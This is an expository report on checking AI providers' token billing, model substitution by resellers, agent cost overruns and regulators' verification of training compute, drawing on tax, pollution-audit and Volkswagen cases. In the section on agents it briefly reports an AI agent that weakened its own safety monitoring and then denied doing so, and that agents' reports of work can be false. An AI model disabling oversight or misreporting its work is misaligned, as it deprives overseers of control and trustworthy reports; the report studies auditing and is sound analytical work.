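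One gateway reported 365,097 output tokens for the conversation, 82 percent more than OpenAI's own service reported, and its charge matched its reported usage exactly. Its answers may have been longer, or a different model may have written some of them, but padding the token count would have produced the same result. Comparing charges with reported usage also misses lost discounts, because Lin and colleagues calculated the expected cost without a cache discount if a gateway didn't give one. On OpenAI's own service, almost half the input tokens came from the cache at a lower price.

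Ten gateways are too few to estimate an error rate reliably. Even if the ten were a random sample, two failures would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.

### Do resellers' token counts match the official ones?

A better test of the quantity is to send the same request to the reseller and directly to the model's maker. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with relays, gateways that resell access to other companies' models. It studied 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both.

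Five relays reported between about 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. For one question, OpenAI reported 36 input tokens, while two relays each reported 4,416, including 4,224 cached tokens. At the example prices used earlier ($2 per million fresh tokens and $0.20 per million cached ones), each relay's input would cost only about an eighth of a cent, but that is about 17 times as much as OpenAI's.

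The effect on an agent's bill depends on the length of its calls. The same surplus would add only about 1 percent to the input cost of a call with 50,000 input tokens. Another relay typically reported 59,500 extra tokens per request for Claude Opus 5, which would add about 12 percent to the input cost of the same call even if all the extra tokens were cached.

Wu and colleagues could not determine why some relays reported surplus tokens. A relay may add its own instructions to every request, in which case the model does process more text. The relay with the largest surplus appeared to do this, wrapping requests in the instructions of a coding assistant. A relay could also report a false number. Three relays reported too few tokens for Claude Opus 5, typically between 97 and 355 fewer than the official service.

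Six relays let customers read their account balances automatically, so the researchers could check whether these relays charged for the usage they reported. At all six, the balance fell by exactly the cost of the reported tokens at the listed prices. One of the six was among the five with large surpluses, so at least one relay charged for the extra tokens. The match doesn't show that the token counts were correct, because the relay supplied both the balance and the usage report.

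The sample leaves out much of the market. Wu and colleagues did not choose the relays at random, and they excluded services that required cryptocurrency or a large deposit, or that had no English interface. They also compared token counts in only one of the study's two rounds, so the surpluses may have been temporary.

### Correct counts for the wrong model

A correct token count still produces a wrong bill if the customer pays for one model and receives another. Lin and colleagues trained a program to recognise models by their answers. It correctly identified 98 percent of responses from OpenAI's own GPT-4o service, but only 47 and 62 percent of the supposed GPT-4o responses from two gateways. For GPT-5, the lowest share was 13 percent.

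Both of those gateways had charged exactly the expected amount for GPT-4o, so checking invoices alone would have missed the gateways with the most doubtful models. The gateway that overcharged by 62.8 percent did much better on identity, with 90 percent of its responses recognised as GPT-4o.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models, including in countries where the makers do not offer them. The researchers found 17 such services used in 187 research papers and tested eight models at each of three popular ones. In 11 of the 24 cases (46 percent), the answers most closely resembled those of a different model from the one advertised. In three more, the advertised model was the closest match, but the match was much weaker than for the official service. At two services, the supposed GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B,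 a small open model.

To estimate the method's error rate, the researchers tested it on services they had set up themselves, so they knew which model each one ran. The method wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases and missed 5 percent of substitutions. If it were equally accurate on real services, it would produce fewer than one false alarm in 24 tests on average, so false alarms alone could not explain the 11 mismatches. But the trial covered only three advertised models and three substitutions, and real services may alter requests in ways that make the method less accurate.

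Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, so not every mismatch would have saved the seller money. Careless routing or mistaken identification may explain some of these results better than fraud. A model that matched could still perform poorly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 percent there, compared with 84 percent on Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues do not extend their results to the 14 services they did not test.

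Wu and colleagues found similar differences among their relays. Nine of the 20 relays differed in accuracy from the official service on at least one model, and six of those nine differed again when the researchers retested them 11 to 18 days later. Those six included all five relays with large token surpluses. Either altered instructions or a different model combined with false token counts could explain both the extra tokens and the different answers.

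A seller can also overcharge by making the model write more than the question needs. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* tests for this by sending each question twice, once normally and once with an instruction to write a longer answer. If a hidden instruction has already lengthened the normal answer, the extra instruction adds less length. The test flagged 7 of 15 third-party services.

These results are weak evidence of deliberate inflation, and the researchers call them inconclusive. Six of the seven flagged services barely reached the score needed for a flag. All seven advertised GPT-5.4 or a later model, and the test flagged none of the four services offering the older GPT-4o-mini. The researchers had calibrated the test on four open models from other companies. The newer GPT models may respond less to a request for a longer answer, which would cause the test to flag honest services.

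### What is known about the major providers

Nobody has publicly shown that a major model provider inflates its token counts. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a provider could do so without the user knowing, but that doesn't show how often providers do it.

Business Today's *Anthropic, OpenAI customers overbilled by $1.7 million due to billing errors* (2026) estimates total overcharges, but a dollar total doesn't show how often errors occur. Billing errors can come from wrong prices, duplicate charges or missing discounts rather than miscounted usage. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* covers a dispute over how Anthropic advertised the amount of usage in its most expensive Claude plans. A judge found the advertising "plausibly misleading" and let part of the case continue. The ruling doesn't decide whether the advertising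 was misleading, and misleading advertising would not show that Anthropic miscounted tokens.

The lack of proof that providers pad their usage counts is more reassuring for visible text, which any customer could recount, than for hidden reasoning. Invoices would look much the same whether a provider reported hidden reasoning honestly or overstated it by a fifth.

Nobody has published a rate for missing usage reports either. Khan, whose budgeting software relies on providers to report charges truthfully, cites four reports from the Pydantic AI project about usage data that providers omitted. Together with the developers' posts described earlier, they show that usage data goes missing in ordinary use, but not whether this happens in one call in 20, as in the running example, or one in 20,000. A customer could measure its own rate within a day by counting completed and interrupted calls at its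 gateway and checking which came with usage data.

### Agents that overrun budgets and misjudge their own use

Khan's catalogue of 63 budget overruns, from 21 agent projects between 2023 and 2026, also can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many times people ran these agents without trouble. Khan searched the projects' public issue trackers for words such as "budget", "cost" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Of those, 63 were confirmed incidents, and most of the rest were missing features or requests for them. He had chosen many of the projects because users had already complained about costs.

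Khan tried to reduce this bias by choosing 20 popular agent projects without searching for cost complaints. He read 186 of their 3,461 issues in full and found possible budget problems in 12 of the projects. This suggests that the problem is widespread among projects, but it doesn't show how many users are affected, because a project counts the same whether one user overspent or thousands did. Only one person classified these issues, and many of the classifications are based on a title and first comment.

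An overrun also doesn't imply a false usage report, since an agent stuck in a retry loop can report every token accurately and still spend far too much. Retry loops are the largest category in Khan's catalogue, with 27 of the 110 entries. The category closest to misreporting is cost observability (whether users can see what an agent is spending), with 22. The catalogue is therefore better evidence for hard limits than for stricter checks on reports.

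When no measurement is available, a customer might ask the agent for an estimate. Bai and colleagues tested such estimates by letting each agent inspect the code and then predict how many tokens a software repair would take. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, so even the best predictions accounted for only about 15 percent of the variation in token use.

The tendency to underestimate was strongest for input tokens. Two of the eight models also spent more than twice as much on predicting a task's cost as on doing the task. Such forecasts may help a customer spot tasks that are likely to be expensive, but a budget based on them would usually be too small.

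A short trial of a task predicts its cost better than data from other tasks. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran one model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times on five programming tasks, varying the task description and the model's reasoning effort. Predicting a new task's cost from the other four gave a median error of 161 percent. One trial run, which cost 11 cents, reduced the error to 36 percent, and 10 runs reduced it to 25 percent. After one trial, a customer would have to budget 1.9 times the predicted cost to cover the average cost in 90 percent of the settings.

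This is a promising way to set a budget for work that a company repeats often, but it has been tested on only five tasks with one model. The agent succeeded in at least 98 percent of its runs on four of the tasks, so the result may not hold for tasks it often fails. A trial run also relies on the provider's token counts, so it can't check them.

Agents' reports of completed work can be imprecise or outright false. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that an agent had weakened its safety monitoring and then denied doing so.

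### When outsiders measured emissions

Older fields have better evidence on errors in self-reports, because outsiders have been able to take their own measurements. In *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (2018), Karplus, Zhang and Almond compared satellite measurements of sulphur dioxide with readings from monitors that 256 Chinese coal plants ran themselves. After stricter limits took effect in July 2014, the monitors showed concentrations falling by about 14 percent on average.

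The satellite data supported the reported fall in pollution in areas with milder limits, but not in the regions with the strictest ones, where plants had the most to gain from a low reading. This pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that some of those plants falsified their data. Satellites measure pollution over a whole area, and cloud and wind affect their readings, while a monitor measures the gas in one chimney. The comparison is therefore more useful for finding where reports are doubtful than for working out how much any one plant emitted.

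Official figures can also be far too low without anyone lying. In *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain*, also from 2018, Alvarez and colleagues used measurements at oil and gas sites to estimate total emissions. Their estimate was about 60 percent above the official US inventory, which relied largely on multiplying the number of wells, valves and other equipment by average emission rates. Those averages probably missed large releases from equipment that was not working normally.

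More recently, the International Energy Agency's *Global Methane Tracker 2025* put methane emissions from the energy sector about 80 percent above the total that countries had reported to the United Nations. This figure covers coal and other fuels as well as oil and gas, so it doesn't show that the American gap has grown.

The methane results suggest that compute estimates based on formulas could also be too low. If a regulator's method leaves out a source of consumption, the total will be too low even if every company follows the method honestly. Audits of whether companies applied the formula correctly would not reveal the omission. To find it, someone would have to compare the result with a measurement obtained another way.

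### What changes when someone else also reports

Tax authorities have the clearest evidence on whether a second report reduces error. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011) describes an experiment that Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues conducted with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them, so the results describe ordinary taxpayers as well as those who looked suspicious.

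The auditors found that Danish taxpayers had evaded tax on about 40 percent of the income that no third party reported, but on well under 1 percent of the income that an employer, bank or other third party had also reported. The overall rate was about 2 percent because third parties reported most income. When the tax authority later sent some taxpayers letters threatening an audit, they declared more self-reported income, but the letters had no effect on income that third parties also reported.

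American figures follow the same pattern. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, estimates the share of each kind of income that individuals misreport. Its projections for the 2022 tax year group income into four levels, based on how much outside parties report about it.

| Outside reporting | Typical income | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial, and the payer withholds tax | Wages | 1 percent |
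| Substantial, without withholding | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6 percent |
| Some | Capital gains, partnership income | 15 percent |
| Little or none | Sole traders' income, rent | 55 percent |

The IRS based these projections on audits from earlier years and raised the results to allow for income the auditors missed, so the 55 percent depends partly on a statistical model. The Danish auditors made no such allowance, so their figure for self-reported income is probably too low. In both countries, people who want to hide income may also choose work that nobody else reports. The second report may therefore explain only part of the gap between 1 and 55 percent, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

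An average can hide this gap. At the IRS rates, a taxpayer with 95 dollars in wages and 5 dollars from self-employment has an expected error of 95 cents on the wages and 2.75 dollars on the self-employment income, or 3.7 percent overall. The self-employment income is a twentieth of the total but accounts for nearly three-quarters of the error. An AI customer often has the opposite mix. In the earlier example of an invoice for 60 million output tokens, the customer could recount only 2 million, so 97 percent of the total had no second record.

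Employers' reports discourage taxpayers from underreporting wages because they reach the tax authority separately and the taxpayer knows it. Employers also have a reason to report wages in full, since they normally deduct them from their own taxable profits. A second report is much less useful if it copies the first, as a gateway's report copies the provider's token count, or if whoever produced it gains from the same error.

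Wu and colleagues found the surpluses because the official services gave them a second count. A mail server's log or a bank's ledger can likewise provide a second count of an agent's actions. When a second count exists, a customer can reasonably accept most reports and investigate the differences. No second party measures hidden reasoning, so the customer has no independent count to compare with the report.

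The tax results make it unwise to infer that hidden token counts are accurate because the visible ones are. The Danish taxpayers were almost perfectly honest about income that others reported, but this was a poor guide to the rest of their returns. The results don't imply that AI providers misstate hidden tokens by 40 or 55 percent, though. A sole trader can hide a cash payment alone, while falsifying bills at a large company would probably involve several employees, any of whom could expose it.

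For training compute, the nearest equivalent to an employer is a cloud company that rents chips to a developer and records how long they ran. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires the cloud company to send that record to the regulator. A rule requiring this would cover only rented chips, not smuggled chips or those that developers own, so developers with their own data centres would still be the only source for their figures.

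## Whether audits catch a party that wants to deceive them

When nobody else measures the same quantity, an auditor has to inspect the reporting party's own records or equipment. This can expose careless mistakes, but a lying party will also try to influence the audit, for example by choosing a lenient auditor, preparing for the visit or controlling what the auditor sees. The best field evidence comes from a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that compared two ways of hiring and paying pollution auditors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

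### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court set up a scheme requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited the plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its wastewater and exhaust gas, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution board. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

As safeguards, the scheme limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and let the board strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the low prices suggested that many auditors were not doing proper audits. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly 200 to 300 dollars.

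To check the reports, the researchers sent teams from engineering colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements. The auditors had reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit for dust and soot in exhaust gas, but the teams found 59 percent above it. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

Many of the false readings were just below the limit. For dust and soot, 73 percent of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the teams' readings. The cluster alone would not have proved that auditors were lying, because plants might have cleaned up just enough to pass, but the teams' readings ruled out that explanation.

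### Changing who hires and pays the auditor

The trial covered 473 plants in and around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system in 2009 and 2010, while the others kept hiring their own auditors.

In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. The engineering teams repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit.

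In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, a third less than the top group.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, from 29 percent of readings to roughly 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the drop was not due to better auditors.

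The plants in the reformed system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, reports a reduction of 28 percent. The economists' paper found a clear fall only in water pollution, and the size of the overall effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

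The worst polluters accounted for almost all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because more accurate audits changed the behaviour of plants that had reason to fear a serious penalty. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

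Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, even with occasional repeat measurements. Higher fees without repeat measurements would let auditors keep the extra money and continue to invent readings. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of an honest audit. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some separate evidence for its effect. But every auditor in the reformed system got it at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

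About three in ten plants in the trial filed no audit in a given year, and the reform did not significantly change that share. The trial's two years may also have been too short to show whether the engineering teams would eventually collude with the auditors they were checking.

### A test that the cars could recognise

An honest examiner with an accurate instrument can still get a misleading result if the party being tested knows when the test is happening. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's web page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The agency's first allegations, in September 2015, covered about 482,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2015,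 according to Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015).

Auditors in Gujarat recorded false readings, whereas the official tests of Volkswagen's cars could measure the exhaust correctly, because software made the cars run clean during the test. More accurate instruments would therefore not have exposed the deception. Nor would a second examiner repeating the same procedure, because the software would have recognised that test too.

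Regulators discovered Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests only after independent analysis of the cars' emissions, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. EPA then told manufacturers that it would add evaluations designed to look for such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. Such evaluations are hard to cheat when the carmaker doesn't know what form they will take.

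Gujarat's auditors also arranged their visits in advance, even under the reformed system, so a plant could have run its pollution controls only on those days. The unannounced repeat visits made this riskier for the plant. Auditing model providers by sampling calls after billing, as suggested earlier, largely avoids the problem. Deciding what the auditor should examine is harder, and researchers have proposed three kinds of evidence.

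### A sealed record of the hidden reasoning

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of hidden reasoning that doesn't reveal the full text. The provider first uses a program the auditor specified to convert each hidden token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The provider then combines each token's embedding with an embedding of the surrounding block of text, typically a few hundred tokens long, and runs the result through a hash function to get a short fingerprint.

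The provider then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one fingerprint is left, which it gives to the auditor. This structure is a hash tree. A tree for 3,000 tokens has 4,096 places, because the number of places has to be a power of two. The auditor can pick any token and check that it belongs to the tree using 12 other hashes, since $2^{12} = 4{,}096$.

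The tree shows that the provider committed to 3,000 tokens, but some of them could be meaningless filler. CoIn therefore also uses two small neural networks to check relevance. One estimates whether a sample of tokens fits the block they came from, and the other whether the block fits the final answer. The auditor starts with about 30 percent of the blocks and examines more if those don't pass. If the response still fails after the auditor has checked every block, the customer can ask the provider to justify the charge by showing the original reasoning.

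In tests, the better version of CoIn caught an average of 94.7 percent of inflated responses when the researchers added three fake tokens for every real one. A provider that did this would charge 4 dollars for 1 dollar's worth of reasoning. When only a tenth of the tokens were fake, the detection rate was 40.1 percent.

CoIn can also wrongly flag honest providers, because genuine reasoning includes abandoned ideas that have little to do with the final answer. The network that compares blocks with answers wrongly rejected about 12 percent of genuine blocks. The full procedure gives the provider further chances to pass, but a customer still couldn't treat one failed response as proof of fraud.

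The audit also reveals some of what the provider wants to hide. With blocks of 256 tokens, the auditor saw embeddings for an average of 38 percent of the blocks in an honest response. Sun and colleagues tried to reconstruct the hidden text from the material an auditor receives, and recovered much of its meaning but little of its wording. A provider worried about competitors copying its model might still object to revealing the meaning.

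### Estimating the reasoning from the answer

Much of the same research team soon criticised this kind of audit. In *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that cryptographic records offer little assurance when the provider controls the entire process that creates them. Their alternative, PALACE, predicts the number of hidden tokens in a call from the customer's question and the model's answer, so it needs no record of that call's hidden reasoning.

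The provider first releases a set of sample questions with the model's full reasoning and answers. The auditor trains a small language model on these to predict the length of the reasoning. A separate program sorts questions by subject, so that a version trained on mathematics handles mathematical questions. The auditor then compares the predictions with the provider's bill.

The table gives the results for one version of PALACE, built on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

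| Subject | Predictions within 33 percent of the true length | Error in the total for all questions |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 88 percent | 5 percent |
| Mathematics | 64 percent | 7 percent |
| Programming | 58 percent | 8 percent |
| Medicine | 60 percent | 17 percent |

PALACE's predictions of hidden token counts are too rough to settle a dispute about one call. Its totals over many calls are more accurate because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out, so it is more useful for checking a monthly bill. Suppose it predicted 50 million hidden tokens for a month of general questions and the provider charged for 60 million. That 20 percent gap would be four times the usual error in the total. For medical questions, the same gap would be only slightly larger than the usual error, so it would be weak evidence of overcharging.

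A customer can run this check on past calls without sending special requests, so the provider has no test to recognise. But the auditor learns what normal reasoning looks like from samples that the provider supplied. Wang and colleagues say these samples must be verifiable and come entirely from the provider's own models. They tested PALACE on open models whose reasoning anyone can read, so they didn't have to rely on a commercial provider for honest samples.

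### A statistical test for visible text

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* covers the case where a provider splits a visible answer into more tokens than the model produced, as in the earlier "Damascus" example. The test it proposes looks for a pattern across many answers instead of recounting each one separately.

The auditor needs access to the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token. From these, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly the same text, and subtracts that from the number the provider reported. If $E_i$ is the difference for answer $i$, the auditor keeps a running score $M$:

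$$M_i = M_{i-1}\,(1 + \lambda E_i), \qquad M_0 = 1$$

The constant $\lambda$ controls how strongly each answer affects the score. The auditor accuses the provider once the score exceeds 20.

The score works like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and repeatedly bets that the next reported count will be above average. If the provider is honest, the differences between the reported counts and the average even out to zero, so the game is fair. Someone who plays a fair game without going into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 dollar into 20. An auditor who waits for the score to reach 20 before accusing a provider will therefore falsely accuse an honest one at most 5 percent of the time, however long the audit lasts. Many ordinary statistical tests lose this protection if the auditor keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they seem suspicious.

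In the tests with a small Llama model, $\lambda$ was 0.07. Ignoring chance variation, the score would rise by 7 percent per answer if a provider added one token to every answer, and it would exceed 20 after about 45 answers, or about 16 if the provider added three tokens to each. In simulations, the test caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers, and it flagged no honest providers in 150 audits for each of three models.

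The false-alarm guarantee matters because an accusation can ruin a provider's reputation. The test can also use bills that customers saved earlier, so it could still catch a provider that stopped cheating when it heard about an audit. If a provider gradually cheats less, the test takes longer to catch it, but customers also lose less.

The test's main limitation is that it needs the model's probabilities, which an auditor can get directly from an open model but must get from the company if the model is private. The researchers point out that the EU's AI Act lets authorities obtain the source code of high-risk AI systems in some cases. But that power is for checking whether those systems comply with the Act, and it doesn't give the same right to a customer disputing a bill. The test also doesn't cover hidden reasoning, because it needs the text.

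### What makes an audit hard to deceive

In May 2026, Hoque and colleagues found that large over-reporting can pass CoIn, PALACE and the sequential test, because the provider under audit supplies the evidence. The table compares these three methods with Gujarat's audits and the Volkswagen tests.

| Audit | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who supplies the evidence | Can the audited party foresee the check? |
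|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant, at a price it negotiates | The auditor, who may not have measured anything | Yes |
| Gujarat, reformed system | A random draw | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The auditor, with a second team repeating a fifth of the readings | The visits, but not the repeats |
| Official tests of Volkswagen's cars | The carmaker for its own tests, EPA for repeats | Mostly the carmaker | The car, while running the carmaker's software | Yes |
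| CoIn | Left open | Left open | The provider | It knows an audit is possible, but not which tokens the auditor will choose |
| PALACE | Left open | Left open | The provider supplies the samples, the customer the questions and answers | No, if the auditor uses past calls |
| Sequential test | Left open | Left open | The provider supplies the token counts and, for private models, the probabilities | No, if the auditor uses past bills |

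The proposals for AI audits all assume a trustworthy auditor without explaining who would appoint or pay one. Sun and colleagues suggest that a provider could ideally run CoIn itself to prove its honesty. That would give the provider more control over the audit than Gujarat's plants had under the old system.

India's later reforms suggest that the source of the money matters less than who chooses the auditor and sets the fee. In January 2015, Gujarat's pollution board adopted random assignment, a predetermined fee and repeat checks by academic auditors, according to 3ie (2019), which funds policy evaluations. J-PAL adds that software now assigns the auditors, so officials can't choose them either. Plants still pay for their audits, but the fee is fixed and they can't switch auditors.

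India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to a summary by TaxTMI, an Indian legal information service. They forbid auditors from having financial or other ties to the companies they audit. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules don't address conflicts of interest over payment and leave fees to later government guidelines. If those guidelines let plants bargain over the fee, auditors could again have a reason to skip the measurements.

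AI customers could copy the Gujarat reforms fairly easily. A group of large customers could pay fixed fees into a common fund, which would pick an auditor for each provider at random and hire a second firm to repeat one audit in five. The contracts would have to require providers to accept the auditor and let both firms choose which calls to check after the provider has billed for them. This would deal with lenient auditors and with providers that behave well only during tests.

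It would not give either firm independent evidence of the hidden reasoning. The repeat measurements in Gujarat worked because the second team could take its own sample of water or gas from the plant. A second auditor of hidden tokens would get the same records from the same provider and probably reach the same conclusion. IMMACULATE and TokenProv, the proof and receipt systems described earlier, are more promising if the evidence includes proof that the model did the work.

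### Why an imperfect audit can still be worth having

Supporters of these audits can reply that an audit only has to make cheating less profitable, even if a provider can sometimes deceive it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that CoIn is weak when a provider inflates its bill only slightly, but point out that the provider then has less to gain.

Suppose a customer audits 2 percent of responses, each of which should cost 1 dollar. A provider that overcharges by 10 cents per response has a 40.1 percent chance of failing an audit by CoIn. Under the deterrence condition from the discussion of penalties, a penalty of about 12.50 dollars for each failed audit would remove its expected profit. A provider that overcharges by 3 dollars has a 94.7 percent chance of failing, and the penalty would have to be about 158 dollars. A penalty large enough to deter the 3-dollar overcharge would therefore also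 deter the 10-cent one, even though CoIn misses most overcharges that small.

The audit reform in Gujarat supports the same argument. The reformed audits still let through about a fifth as many false reports as the old ones, but the dirtiest plants reduced their pollution. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300.

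An audit that a determined cheat would pass may still expose software faults, because a provider that overcharges by accident isn't trying to hide it.

The argument is much weaker against a provider that has studied the audit. CoIn's detection rates come from cheating that its designers simulated. If each audit had an independent 40.1 percent chance of catching a cheat, five audits would catch about 92 percent of cheats. But a provider that knows how to pass can pass all five, and a larger penalty won't deter it, because it will almost never have to pay.

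An audit that is easy to deceive can also give a dishonest party a clean record. Gujarat's pollution board knew that the old reports were unreliable and gave most of them only a formal review, so plants were paying for audits that had little effect. A customer who trusted such reports would be worse off, especially if they relaxed a spending cap because the provider had passed. A failed audit is a good reason to investigate a bill, but a customer should not remove other limits because of a pass unless the auditor had evidence the provider could not have influenced.

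## Whether regulators can confirm declared compute from outside

A developer can misstate the compute it used, but training a large model requires chips, electricity, buildings and staff. Other companies make the chips, supply the power and sometimes own the buildings. A regulator can therefore look for physical evidence, which a customer disputing a bill for hidden reasoning doesn't have.

In an April 2026 review, Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures from the companies. None had an independent technical way to check a reported total or find an undisclosed training run.

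According to Baker and colleagues, a regulator has to confirm that the developer's chips did the work it declared. The regulator also has to rule out undeclared work, both on chips it knows about and on chips it doesn't. Compute accounting can cover the known chips, while finding the others depends on sales records, tracking and intelligence.

### How compute accounting works

Compute accounting resembles an electricity company's network balance, with chip-hours in place of kilowatt-hours. The regulator starts with a register in which each owner lists the type, serial number and location of every AI chip it has, and inspectors visit to count the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors also install security cameras so that nobody can remove chips after the count. Multiplying the number of chips by the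 hours in the period gives the chip-hours that the owner has to explain.

The owner then declares which chips ran each job, when they ran it, and whether the job trained a model or answered users' requests. The owner also records idle time and repairs. The regulator checks a sample of the entries, either by rerunning part of a job or by comparing its power use and network traffic with those of known kinds of work.

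Finally, the regulator subtracts the verified chip-hours from the total and converts the remainder into arithmetic operations:

$$R = (T - V) \times 3600 \times H \times U$$

The amount of computation that the known chips could have done in unexplained time is $R = (T - V) \times H \times U$. Here, $T$ is the total number of chip-hours and $V$ is the number verified, while $H$ and $U$ are peak speed and utilisation, as in the EU's hardware formula. If $R$ is below the legal threshold, those chips can't have carried out a prohibited run in that time.

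### An example with 100,000 chips

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. Over 90 days they supply 216 million chip-hours. The regulator verifies 94 percent of these, which leaves 12.96 million unexplained, as much as 6,000 chips would supply if they worked for the whole period. At 40 percent utilisation, the unexplained hours could have produced

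$$12{,}960{,}000 \times 3600 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \approx 1.9 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is almost twice the EU threshold of $10^{25}$. The company may keep poor records, but the regulator can't rule out an undeclared model above the threshold.

The result depends heavily on the speed the regulator assumes.

| Assumed utilisation | FLOP available in the unexplained 6 percent | Unexplained share that would supply $10^{25}$ FLOP |
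|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ | 3.2 percent |
| 60 percent | $2.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 2.1 percent |
| 100 percent | $4.7 \times 10^{25}$ | 1.3 percent |

Assuming typical utilisation is too generous, because a developer with a secret run would try to make the run efficient. The regulator needs to assume a speed that no developer could exceed. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation for a given job and cluster as an unsolved research problem. Assuming chips run at full speed avoids the problem, but then the company has to explain almost 99 percent of its chip-hours.

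The more chips a company has, the smaller the share of computing it can leave unexplained, because the threshold stays the same. With a million chips and 40 percent utilisation, an unexplained share of about 0.3 percent would be enough for $10^{25}$ FLOP. California's threshold is ten times higher, so the company in the example would stay below it even if the regulator assumed the chips ran at full speed.

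Leaving 6 percent of hours unexplained would pass, at least for one 90-day period. But a developer can save a half-trained model and continue later, so the regulator has to carry the unexplained hours forward. If 6 percent went unexplained for a whole year, computing at full speed during those hours would amount to about $1.9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, nearly double California's threshold.

### Checking the declared jobs

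The strongest check is to repeat part of the training. Developers save snapshots of a model as they train it. A verifier can load one, process the same data with the same code, and see whether the result matches the next snapshot, allowing for small rounding differences.

Re-running a sample of the work takes few chips. Suppose the company's records divide its 216 million chip-hours into stretches of 1,000 each, and 3 percent of the stretches have false descriptions. By the sample-size formula used for billing audits, 99 random re-runs have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false stretch. They would take 99,000 chip-hours, less than 0.05 percent of the total, and a cluster of 500 chips could finish them in just over eight days. The calculation assumes that a re-run always exposes a false description.

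It is doubtful that regulators can confirm declared compute by re-running part of a developer's work. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run as an open problem. The verifier also needs the developer's model, data and code, which are among its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart propose repeating the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them, but concede that building one would be difficult.

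A developer can also hide work by exaggerating how many chip-hours a real job used. Suppose it declares that a job took 60 million chip-hours at 30 percent utilisation, when it actually took 40 million at 45 percent. The remaining 20 million chip-hours could supply $2.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation, and they wouldn't appear among the unexplained hours. To catch this, the verifier has to check the result of the re-run and also time it on equipment similar enough for the times to be comparable.

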